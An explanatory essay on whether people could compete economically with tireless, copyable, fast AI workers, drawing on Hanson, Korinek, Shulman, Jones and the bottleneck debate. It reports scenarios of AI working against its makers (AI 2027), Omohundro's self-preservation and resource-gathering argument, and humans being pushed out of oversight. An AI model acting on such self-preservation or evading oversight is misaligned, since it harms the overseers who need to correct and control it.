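# Could humans compete with AIs that work continuously and at high speed for energy, resources and influence?

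## What it means for people and AIs to compete

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can run day and night, their owners can copy them, and more hardware can make them faster. For decades a few economists have asked whether people could compete with such systems for jobs, for energy and other resources, and for influence over how the world runs. A computer can run for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, while the average worker in 2024 put in 1,796 hours in the United States, 1,331 in Germany and 2,193 in Mexico, according to OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT.

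An AI that runs continuously works about five times as many hours as an American does. That gap is large, but hospitals and steelworks already operate around the clock by hiring people in shifts. AI's ability to be copied and to work faster than people widens the gap much more. An AI worker is one running copy of an AI system that carries out tasks as an employee or contractor would. Its running speed is how much work it completes per hour, as a multiple of a person's. An AI worker with a running speed of ten that never stopped would do nearly fifty years of an American's work in one year. The main limit on the number of AI workers is compute, meaning the chips and the power to run them.

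People and AIs can compete for paid work. They can also compete for inputs such as electricity and land, which people need to live and data centres need to operate, and for influence over decisions, from what a company builds to how a government spends its money. A person can lose the competition for work and still do well in the other two.

Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year from her work and another $10,000 from leasing a field to a farmer. AI translation then cuts her earnings from work by nine tenths, but a data-centre company leases the field for $80,000 a year. Her total income rises from $60,000 to $85,000, and she still has her vote. A colleague who rents his flat and owns nothing loses the same wage, and if data centres push up the price of land and power, he pays more for both. Both translators did equally badly in competition with the AI, but she ended up better off because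 she already owned land.

Influence need not follow income either. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay on human minds running as software, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once a voter can make copies of himself. If each copy had a vote, a prosperous landowner could lose her political influence while keeping her land.

### The economic ideas

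Economists usually explain a wage by the worker's marginal product, which is the extra output from adding one more worker. If one more baker lets a bakery sell an extra $200 of bread a day, the bakery will pay that baker up to $200 a day, and it will have to pay close to that if other bakeries are hiring too. The marginal product drops when workers become plentiful relative to everything else, as when a fifth baker at the same oven adds less than the second did.

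Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, applied this to machines that can replace people. In the simplest version of the model, human and machine labour add up to a total, L, and the competitive wage is αY/L, where Y is the economy's output and α is a constant. Suppose machines multiply until L is a hundred times larger, while output grows tenfold. The wage falls to a tenth of its earlier level, while someone who owns a constant fraction of the economy's capital receives ten times as much. Hanson concluded that wages might well fall below what a person needs to survive while income per person rose quickly, so long as people kept their fraction of the capital. Wages could keep rising, however, if the owners of capital put a special value on services that only people can provide.

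A worker's subsistence cost is the cost of keeping it going, which covers food and shelter for a person and power and hardware for an AI worker. If a person needs $20 a day and an AI worker doing the same job needs $2, competition can push the wage down to $2, which is too little for the person to live on.

Investment can produce more bakers' ovens and more chips, but not more of a fixed factor such as land, whose supply doesn't grow when its price rises. The owner of something scarce collects rent, which is income from owning rather than working. The translator's $80,000 is rent. Energy is harder to classify. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, listed it with land among the inputs in limited supply, but they also pointed out that humanity uses only about 0.1% of the energy that the earth receives from the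 sun. Whether energy counts as fixed seems to depend on how much time there is to build more capacity to capture it.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the United States it was 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that began in 1947. Using another measure, Main Street Independent reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. These figures don't show why the share fell, so they are weak evidence about AI. The share can also fall without pay falling, if output grows faster than wages. The bureau's figures show that hourly pay after inflation was about flat over the four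 quarters to mid-2026, down 0.1%.

Absolute advantage means producing more of something per hour than a rival does. Comparative advantage means giving up less to produce it, and a worker can have it even if it is worse at everything. Suppose an AI worker can draft twenty contracts or ten lesson plans in an hour, and a person can draft one of either. The AI worker is better at both, but it gives up two contracts for each lesson plan it drafts, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in lesson plans, and both sides can gain from trade.

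The person may still earn too little to live on. If an AI worker costs a dollar an hour, an AI-written lesson plan costs ten cents. Nobody will pay more than that for a human one of the same quality, so the person earns at most ten cents an hour. In the AEI interview *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek, of the University of Virginia, made the general point that comparative advantage means exchange can benefit both parties but does not guarantee terms that anyone could live on. The person can earn more if AI workers are scarce. If buyers bid the price of an AI worker up to $500 an hour, the lesson plan costs $50 and the person can earn up to $50 an hour. Much of the later argument about wages therefore depends on how scarce compute will be.

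The last idea is the Malthusian economy, in which population growth holds wages at subsistence. In *Essay on Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus described a country where food that used to support seven million people must support seven and a half or eight million. With more labourers than the work requires, wages fall while food prices rise. Hardship discourages marriage, and population growth stops. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land, the food supply catches up with the population, families grow again, and the cycle repeats.

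Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares the Malthusian age with the period after the Industrial Revolution. In the Malthusian age, output depended on land and labour. Land was scarce, and the population grew until workers' marginal product equalled their subsistence cost. After the Industrial Revolution, output depended on capital and labour. Machines multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce input, and output in the advanced countries grew about twentyfold. If machines can do any human job, labour, L, becomes L + M, where M is AI compute and robots, and M can grow as fast as factories can produce it. The combined population of people and machines, most of it machines, could then grow until its members again earn only enough to cover their upkeep.

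### From Malthus to machine agents

Malthus wrote about people competing with other people. David Ricardo considered competition from machines in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in a chapter added to the 1821 edition he wrote that he no longer believed this about labourers. His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and whose men produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, for a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the men build a machine, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages the next year, less than half of what he spent before.

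Ricardo's other case is closer to the present question. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would earn more by using the food of fifty of them to feed horses. He buys the horses, and those fifty men lose their work and their food. Ricardo still did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions arrive gradually, that owners' extra savings would in time hire many of the displaced workers, and that a country that refused machines would see its capital go abroad. The same book contains one of the earliest statements of comparative advantage, which is now used on the opposite side of the debate from the horse example.

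Hanson's 1994 essay considered copies of human minds instead of horses. The copies would multiply until wages fell close to the least that any capable copy would accept. Total wealth would still grow, and people with varied assets "could stop working, yet get richer and richer". This forecast can sound grim or comfortable depending on whom one counts. Hanson said that most of humanity's descendants would live near subsistence. A blogger at Econlib, who reported almost entirely agreeing with him, restated this as humans continuing to consume well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to maintain themselves.

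Both versions assume that people keep their property. Korinek and Stiglitz dropped that assumption in 2017 and considered what would happen if people did not or could not own the AIs. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek then modelled people and machines as two populations drawing on the same fixed factors. Each absorbs resources, supplies labour, and grows or shrinks according to what it gets. Later that year, in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek stated that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. This result shows that a model permits such an economy, but not how likely it is.

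### Who the competitor is

The simplest view is that AIs are property, so the competition is between people who own machines and people who sell their labour. A company owns an AI worker as it owns a lathe, and keeps whatever the AI earns above its running costs.

Who formally owns the machines may matter less than it seems. In Hanson's growth model, investors who finance a new machine can recover their money because they own it, or because it is autonomous and pays off its debts. Korinek likewise wrote that the best outcome for humans could be read as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". In both readings, the machines get enough to cover their subsistence and people get the rents. But an AI that could legally hold property might not stay broke. Korinek wrote that it could accumulate wealth through higher productivity and greater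 patience.

AIs might also be agents with aims of their own. Korinek and Stiglitz borrowed the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that a sufficiently intelligent entity would tend to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these make almost any final goal easier to reach. Korinek added that an entity can absorb resources without being conscious, and can do so outside the market, as computer viruses do. Property law protects people against such agents only while people can enforce it. Korinek and Stiglitz thought people might be able to enforce it as long as they could threaten to switch the computers off, but that with a large enough gap in intelligence they would be like a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults. How far AI agents will act on their own is uncertain. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, considered it possible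 that within a decade agents across the economy will carry out long, complex tasks with little direct human oversight.

People could also find themselves competing with the firms and states that run the AIs. Korinek called large technology companies harbingers of artificial agents because they absorb great quantities of resources to maintain and improve themselves, they accumulate wealth, and their shareholders have little control over them. The comparison is loose, since companies still need human staff and customers, but it would become closer as AI workers replaced the staff. Similarly, a government could need much less from its citizens if AI workers ran its offices and taxes on data centres funded it.

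### Five positions

The arguments about how these contests would end fall into five positions.

- AIs that work without rest, in many copies and at high running speed, would outpace human workers, scientists and institutions so far that people could no longer keep up.
- Fast AIs would spend much of their time waiting, because experiments, construction and human approval are bottlenecks, steps that limit the whole until more of them gets done.
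- Growing demand from AIs would drive up the price of energy and land until most people could not afford what they need to live.
- People would go on earning a living, because comparative advantage, scarce compute and a taste for human service would leave them work that pays.
- Even under full automation, when AI and robots can do every task that now earns a person a wage, people could live well from what they own or from a share that governments pass on to them.

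## The case that AIs working without rest would outpace people

People who expect AIs to outpace humans usually argue that AIs' advantages multiply one another, so several modest ones can produce an enormous total. An AI worker can run for more hours in a year than a person can and do more in each hour. Its owner can also copy it, choose the best performer to copy, and pass on what one copy learns to all the others.

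If a person works about 1,800 hours a year, an AI working nonstop at ten times human speed would do about 49 years of that person's work in one year. It would finish ten years of the person's work, or 18,000 hours, in 75 days.

If the owner runs a thousand copies, together they do about 49,000 person-years of work in a year. They can translate a thousand long books about a thousand times faster than one copy could. But only one copy at a time can work on a mathematical proof in which every step uses the result of the step before, so a proof that would take a person ten years still takes 75 days.

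| Who does the work | Person-years of work in one calendar year | Time to finish ten years of successive thought |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 10 years |
| One AI worker at human speed | 4.9 | about 2 years |
| One AI worker at 10 times human speed | 49 | 75 days |
| 1,000 AI workers at 10 times human speed | 49,000 | 75 days |
| One AI worker at 1,000 times human speed | 4,900 | 18 hours |

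Most projects mix the two kinds of work. A team that never stops needs (W/k) × [(1 − p) + p/n] hours to finish one, where W is the hours of human work in the project, k is the running speed as a multiple of human speed, n is the number of copies and p is the fraction of the work that copies can share. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. If copies can share half of an 18,000-hour project, one copy at ten times human speed takes 75 days. A thousand copies take about 37.5 days, and so do a million. Doubling the running speed of either team brings the time under 19 days.

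### Fast minds and large groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A "speed superintelligence" does what a human mind does, but faster, while a collective one is made up of many smaller minds. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's illustration that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. To such a mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, so it might have to wait what feels like a long time for anything physical to happen.

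*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide also points out that groups have their own advantage when their members know different things. A thousand copies of the same AI worker would start without it because they would all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

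Each added researcher may also contribute less than the last. In the discussion under the guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figure comes from an unpublished analysis and deserves little weight. But on either explanation, a thousand times as many scientists would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

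Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has worked on these questions for about twenty years, argues that progress could speed up if AIs did the research, even with steeply diminishing returns. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 podcast interview, he cited research on a period when the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the labour and investment behind that improvement rose only 18-fold. A millionfold gain in computing could supply vastly more AI researchers than the 18-fold increase required. Shulman conceded that progress would slow if some other necessary input failed to keep pace, and his figures are for computer chips, where progress has been unusually fast.

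However, running AIs faster leaves less chip capacity for running more copies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that in 2027, 1,000 specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies of one very large AI model at 45 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each fast copy works thirty times as fast, but the fast group as a whole produces only about a fifteenth as much. Fewer, faster copies are therefore useful for a proof, where each step depends on earlier ones, but a poor choice for a thousand translations, which can be done at the same time.

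Customers can already pay more for a faster AI. In early 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, it was 2.5 times faster and cost up to six times as much. The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *fast mode* page lists a price of $150 per million tokens of output for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but $50 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommended the original fast mode for jobs such as live debugging, and standard speed for long unsupervised runs. This suggests that customers have been paying for speed mostly when a person is waiting.

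### Copying the best worker

Training a surgeon takes about a decade, and a health service that wants a thousand surgeons must pay for that training a thousand times. An AI developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs, so it can afford to train the model far more thoroughly than anyone would train a person. It can also copy its best result rather than an average one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended this to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A firm could copy a team that had worked well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. Copies of one chief executive could replace every middle manager, so no subordinates would pursue their own aims. A central AI could absorb what all the copies had learned from customers and colleagues, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. Human companies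 are bad at reproducing themselves because their skills and habits depend on particular people. Patel thought that AI firms could copy what worked and would outgrow human ones, but he gave only a 25% chance that fully automated firms will work roughly this way.

The value of better training and shared learning is hard to quantify. In the 2023 interview, Shulman guessed that one advanced chip running software as efficient as a human mind would do the work of 40 or more of today's AI and chip researchers. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of ten has to come from the AI's wider education, its concentration on the task and its ability to match the best people in the field. That factor is Shulman's judgement about software that did not exist at the time.

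### How large the advantage could get

Hanson (2016) worked out the consequences in more detail than anyone else in *The Age of Em*. The book returned to the copied minds of his 1994 essay, now called emulations, or "ems", and supposed that engineers would make them by scanning human brains. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, an em that thinks twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, though no more memory. Ems could run at many speeds, and Hanson took 1,000 times human speed as typical. Employers would train one em and copy it many times. Most of the work would go to short-lived copies that start a task, finish it within hours and then end or retire.

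If an em earns $20 an hour and its hardware rents for $2, anyone with the right to copy it can rent another computer, start another em and keep the $18 difference. People will keep doing this until the gap nearly closes. Hanson estimated that once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs, almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and that all humans would have to retire. He expected humans to be rich as a group, as he had in 1994.

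Hanson's ems do tire. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, grow inflexible with age, and retire after a century or so of experience. In his account, the economy doubles every few weeks largely because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. He wrote that faster minds alone "should not much increase growth".

Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Instead, AI models now do paid work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about wages still applies to these models because it requires only a capable worker that is cheap to copy, though much of what he wrote about ems' habits and personalities does not.

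Shulman made a simpler calculation in 80,000 Hours' 2024 *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. An equally skilled AI worker running for all 8,760 hours of a year would do $876,000 worth of work, while a person at that rate earns about $180,000. Shulman said an H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost around $30,000 and had raw computing power close to that of a human brain, though less memory. At $100 an hour, a chip that did one such person's job would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days.

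The $876,000 figure assumes that there are few AI workers. By Hanson's reasoning, the hourly rate would fall as their number grew. At $4 an hour, an AI worker would earn about $35,000 a year and take about 310 days to earn back the price of its chip, leaving aside the cost of power. An investor might well buy another chip even at that rate. Shulman's calculation is therefore best read as a measure of how strong the incentive to build AI workers would be at the start, not of what they would earn once there were billions of them.

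Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may slow it down. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million such geniuses have appeared, taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thought such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

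The most specific numbers come from AI 2027 (2025), a month-by-month scenario by a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. By September 2027, a fictional company is running 300,000 copies of its best AI researcher at about 50 times human speed, so each week is like a year for them. Dean's compute forecast, a supplement to the scenario, gives about a million copies at the same speed by the end of 2027. They would do more than 240 million person-years of work annually, more than all American workers do, and all of it would go into one company's research. Dean's table lists only 600,000 copies for the same quarter, and he presented these numbers as conditional on the scenario's rapid progress.

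*AI 2027* does not predict that research would speed up in proportion to so much added labour. In its scenario for September 2027, 300,000 fast copies make progress only about 50 times faster, because the company lacks the compute to run enough experiments. The team behind the scenario has also had doubts about its dates. On the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a member said that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved later by the time they published, although nearly all of them considered 2027 among the most likely years. In July 2025 the team moved its median date for an AI that outdoes the best human coders later by a year and a half.

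### Why people would drop out of the loop

None of this would displace people if every AI worker had to stop and ask a person before acting. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that competition would make these pauses too great a disadvantage.

Suppose an AI settles an insurance claim in six minutes and a human reviewer then takes 24 minutes to check it. The AI gets through two claims an hour instead of ten. Each claim is worth $100 to the insurer, and one in fifty contains an error that the reviewer would catch. If an error costs $1,000, skipping the review loses $20 per claim on average. But the insurer then makes $800 an hour from ten claims at $80 each, instead of $200 an hour from two claims at $100 each. It does better without the reviewer even before counting her wage. Running more copies of the AI alongside her doesn't help much, because she can check only two and a half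 claims an hour.

The result changes if errors are expensive. In this example, the review pays for itself once an error costs more than $4,000. Above $5,000, the insurer would keep the review no matter how fast its AI became, because each unchecked claim would lose money on average. So the pressure to remove people depends heavily on what mistakes cost and who pays for them. An insurer that can leave the customer with the cost of a wrong decision will drop the review much sooner than one that a court will hold liable.

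Shulman expected companies to face pressure to replace even their top managers with AIs, because managers are expensive and their decisions matter a great deal. He thought a firm with an AI in charge would earn more for its shareholders, or would survive when others went bankrupt. If the law required a human to decide, he expected the firm to employ someone to "rubber stamp" the AI's advice, and to lobby to change the law. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes many companies ending up with a human board, some human staff for tasks that suit them, and effectively no humans in between.

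Governments would face a similar choice. Shulman argued that if one country restricted the building of AI-run industry, another could become a haven for it and multiply its income a hundredfold. Its rivals would then fear for their security as well as their wealth. In *AI 2027*, the company's safety team finds signs that the newest AI is working against its makers and asks to shelve it, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. When a year of progress takes a week, pausing for a month so that people can investigate means losing about four years of progress. A government can pause without falling behind only if it can verify that its rivals have paused too, and Shulman said that countries would need to negotiate and prepare agreements to do this years in advance.

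People may also keep formal control but stop exercising it. In *AI 2027*, the human researchers work in shifts around the clock to follow what the AIs are doing. In June 2027, research would still slow by half without the humans. By September, they can barely keep up, and their role resembles that of a board of directors.

That is fiction, but there is some evidence that real reviewers wear out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that developers of AI agents leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it. They also cited research in several fields which found that long use of automated systems weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, called the result approval fatigue, where people just approve after twenty requests.

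Neely also reported Anthropic's figures on its own staff. They used 10% of their agent sessions to manage other agents, write their standing instructions and check their output, and that share rose to 22% in six months. In the same data, a person going home for the night was counted as a bottleneck. Neely warned against generalizing from one company, and the rise could equally mean that people there are putting more effort into supervision.

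Security specialists have begun to expect large deployments of AI agents to outgrow human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported that businesses will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that having a human check them isn't always advisable. Mitchell and colleagues instead want developers to design agents around what a human overseer needs, and to give those needs as much weight as the agents' abilities. Neely favoured fewer requests for approval, a short list of actions that always need it, and a second check by a different system. Measures like these would keep people in charge of the most important decisions but remove them from most others.

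### What "tireless" means

An AI worker doesn't need sleep, but the customer pays for every hour it runs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at more than 80 tokens per second and $40 per million output tokens. At 80 tokens per second, nonstop output would cost about $11.50 an hour, or roughly $100,000 a year, plus the charge for the text the model reads. A customer who has only eight hours of useful work a day for the model gains nothing by running it longer.

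A $30,000 AI chip that lasts five years costs its owner about 70 cents an hour, whether it is busy or idle. This gives owners a reason to find work for it overnight and to dislike any process that has to wait for an office to open.

An AI can also lose track of a long task. Amodei noted in January 2026 that the testing organisation METR had found Claude Opus 4.5 able to do tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. If an AI has an even chance of getting through each four-hour stretch without a serious mistake, it has about one chance in a thousand of getting through a forty-hour job without one. Later models can handle longer tasks, but the same calculation applies to them over longer stretches. An AI left alone after making a mistake could keep building on it at full speed.

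If a reliable test follows each stretch of work and the AI repeats the stretches that fail, it needs two attempts per stretch on average. The forty-hour job then takes about eighty hours of work, or eight hours of running at ten times human speed. Shulman similarly suggested in 2023 that developers could make up for the weaknesses of early AI workers by running many cheap copies and taking a majority vote. A programmer can often write a test that runs in seconds, but testing a new drug or a change to a school curriculum may take years, and an AI that works through the night has to wait as long for the result as a person would.

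## The case that slow steps would hold fast AIs back

Amdahl's law limits faster AI workers in much the same way as it limits extra copies. Suppose AIs take over a share f of a project's time and do that part s times faster, while the rest goes on at its old pace. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project would take people 100 weeks, and AIs can do 90 weeks of that work 100 times faster, in 0.9 weeks. If the other ten weeks can't be shortened, the project takes 10.9 weeks, which is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AIs would still need those ten weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed ten times.

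| Share of the project that AIs speed up | AIs 10 times faster | AIs 100 times faster | No limit on AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AIs are fast, making them even faster achieves little. In the 100-week project, doubling their speed again saves less than half a week, while halving the slow steps saves five weeks. Much of the disagreement over how far AIs would outpace people is about how much time the slow steps take and whether AIs could shorten them.

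### Weak links in the economy

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a pattern that William Baumol observed in 1967, now called Baumol's cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of industries that improve slowly, including many services, grows. If farms learn to grow food at a tenth of the cost, people eat only a little more, so they spend less of their income on food and more on things like nursing. The next improvement in farming then affects a smaller part of the economy. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that this could hold growth down to the pace of "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

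How much slow steps hold back fast ones depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Car bodies and wheels have an elasticity near zero, because a factory with a million bodies and four wheels can sell only one car. If the elasticity between tasks is below one, output stays finite even when machines do most tasks infinitely well, because the tasks they can't do limit it. Aghion and colleagues found that growth in that case explodes only if machines take over every task. If the elasticity is exactly one, automating a large enough fraction of tasks can be enough.

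One of the three, Charles Jones, later quantified this with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where c is those tasks' share of the economy and σ is the elasticity.

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If machines became infinitely good at all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%. With an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, it would rise by less than a fifth. (At one half, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − c), which is the ceiling in Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time.)

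The history of computers gives some support for a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, although their computers have 100 million times more transistors. Conversable Economist's summary of his article, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), adds that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, while electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

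Weak links delay fast growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, but they prevent it only if people must always do some essential tasks. In one scenario, machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people do, as they have across American business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, all machines improve 9.5% a year faster than people do, as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. But if 5% of tasks always need a person, even infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output only about 3.6 times, at the elasticity of substitution between tasks that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

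*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this view of bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks and bases its pace of automation on the past, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are also rough. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over, and called this measurement "heroic".

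Their fast scenario may be too slow for thinking tasks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. That is an improvement of about two and a half times each year, compared with 9.5% in the scenario. More efficient training doesn't make a machine better at nursing, so we can't infer much about the whole economy from this comparison. But automating a slow step becomes more profitable as it holds up everything else, and the economist Pascual Restrepo has proved in a model that all such bottleneck work is eventually automated.

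### Where AIs would have to wait

Some of the delays that are hardest to shorten are in biology. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. A mouse lives for two years or more, so testing whether a compound lengthens its life takes that long. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes the design of a cancer drug as a long chain of tasks. Researchers find the mutation responsible, work out how the protein behaves, look for a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. In his model, the benefit of a slightly better AI depends on the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If that share is 20%, an AI that is 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. The share falls as the AI improves, because the AI's work gets cheaper and more of the budget goes to everything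 else.

Clinical trials take longer still. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed it in one second would have saved two days. Some of the eleven months was unavoidable, since volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart and researchers then had to see who fell ill. The wait was also partly a choice, because deliberately infecting volunteers could have given an answer sooner, at a risk to their health.

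Construction is slow partly because concrete has to harden and parts have to arrive, and partly because some things must be built before others. A chip factory needs specialised machines, which come from other factories with suppliers of their own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that improvements in AI hardware usually depend on cycles of manufacturing and construction that last years. Robots that worked through the night could shorten these cycles, but somebody would have to build the robots first.

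Governments decide how long permits take. An office that gives neighbours six months to object to a power line could give them six weeks, or could use AI to read the objections in an afternoon. But the neighbours would still need time to learn about the plan and respond, and the delay exists partly for their benefit.

### AI as a normal technology

Organisations also take time to change. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan used this history as a precedent for AI in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*.

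Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and companies to adopt the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so a jump in what models can do need not cause a jump in what companies do with them. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it could still have very large effects. They expected people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

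They later restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, and extended it to AIs that improve themselves. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys an AI, so people have many opportunities to shape its effects after developers build it. This reasoning is weaker when the developer is also the first user. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use new systems internally first, and could automate much of their own research before outsiders knew about it.

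Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the 2025 essay also assumes each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use. This is plausible for self-driving cars, which have to encounter unusual situations on real roads, but less so for programming, where an AI can write code, run it and learn from the result without any customers. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

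In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, as they launched a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They now put more weight on removing delays. They wrote that pointing out that clinical trials take years is only the start of the analysis, and that the next step is to ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could speed up drug testing. They criticised people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay held that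 people could keep control of AI without drastic policy changes.

New companies may not need much time to reorganise. A hospital with 5,000 staff would have to change thousands of jobs to make full use of AI workers, but a firm that starts with AI workers has no old routines to replace. If such firms could grow by copying themselves, as Patel imagined, they could take an older company's customers before it finished adapting. This would be easier in software than in medicine, where a new firm needs licences, buildings and patients who trust it.

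### Whether compute limits automated AI research

Even AI research, which is done entirely on computers, can be held back, because testing an idea often means training a model, and that takes chips. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 useful experiments a month. Replacing its thousand researchers with a million AIs would not raise that number, though the AIs could choose better experiments, catch mistakes before each run and learn more from the results. The dispute is about how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

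Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model it could, because compute and labour were substitutes. They then accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, since an experiment on a small model may not show what works on a large one. In this version compute and labour were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back even an enormous research staff. Whether the data point to a bottleneck therefore depends on how large experiments have to be.

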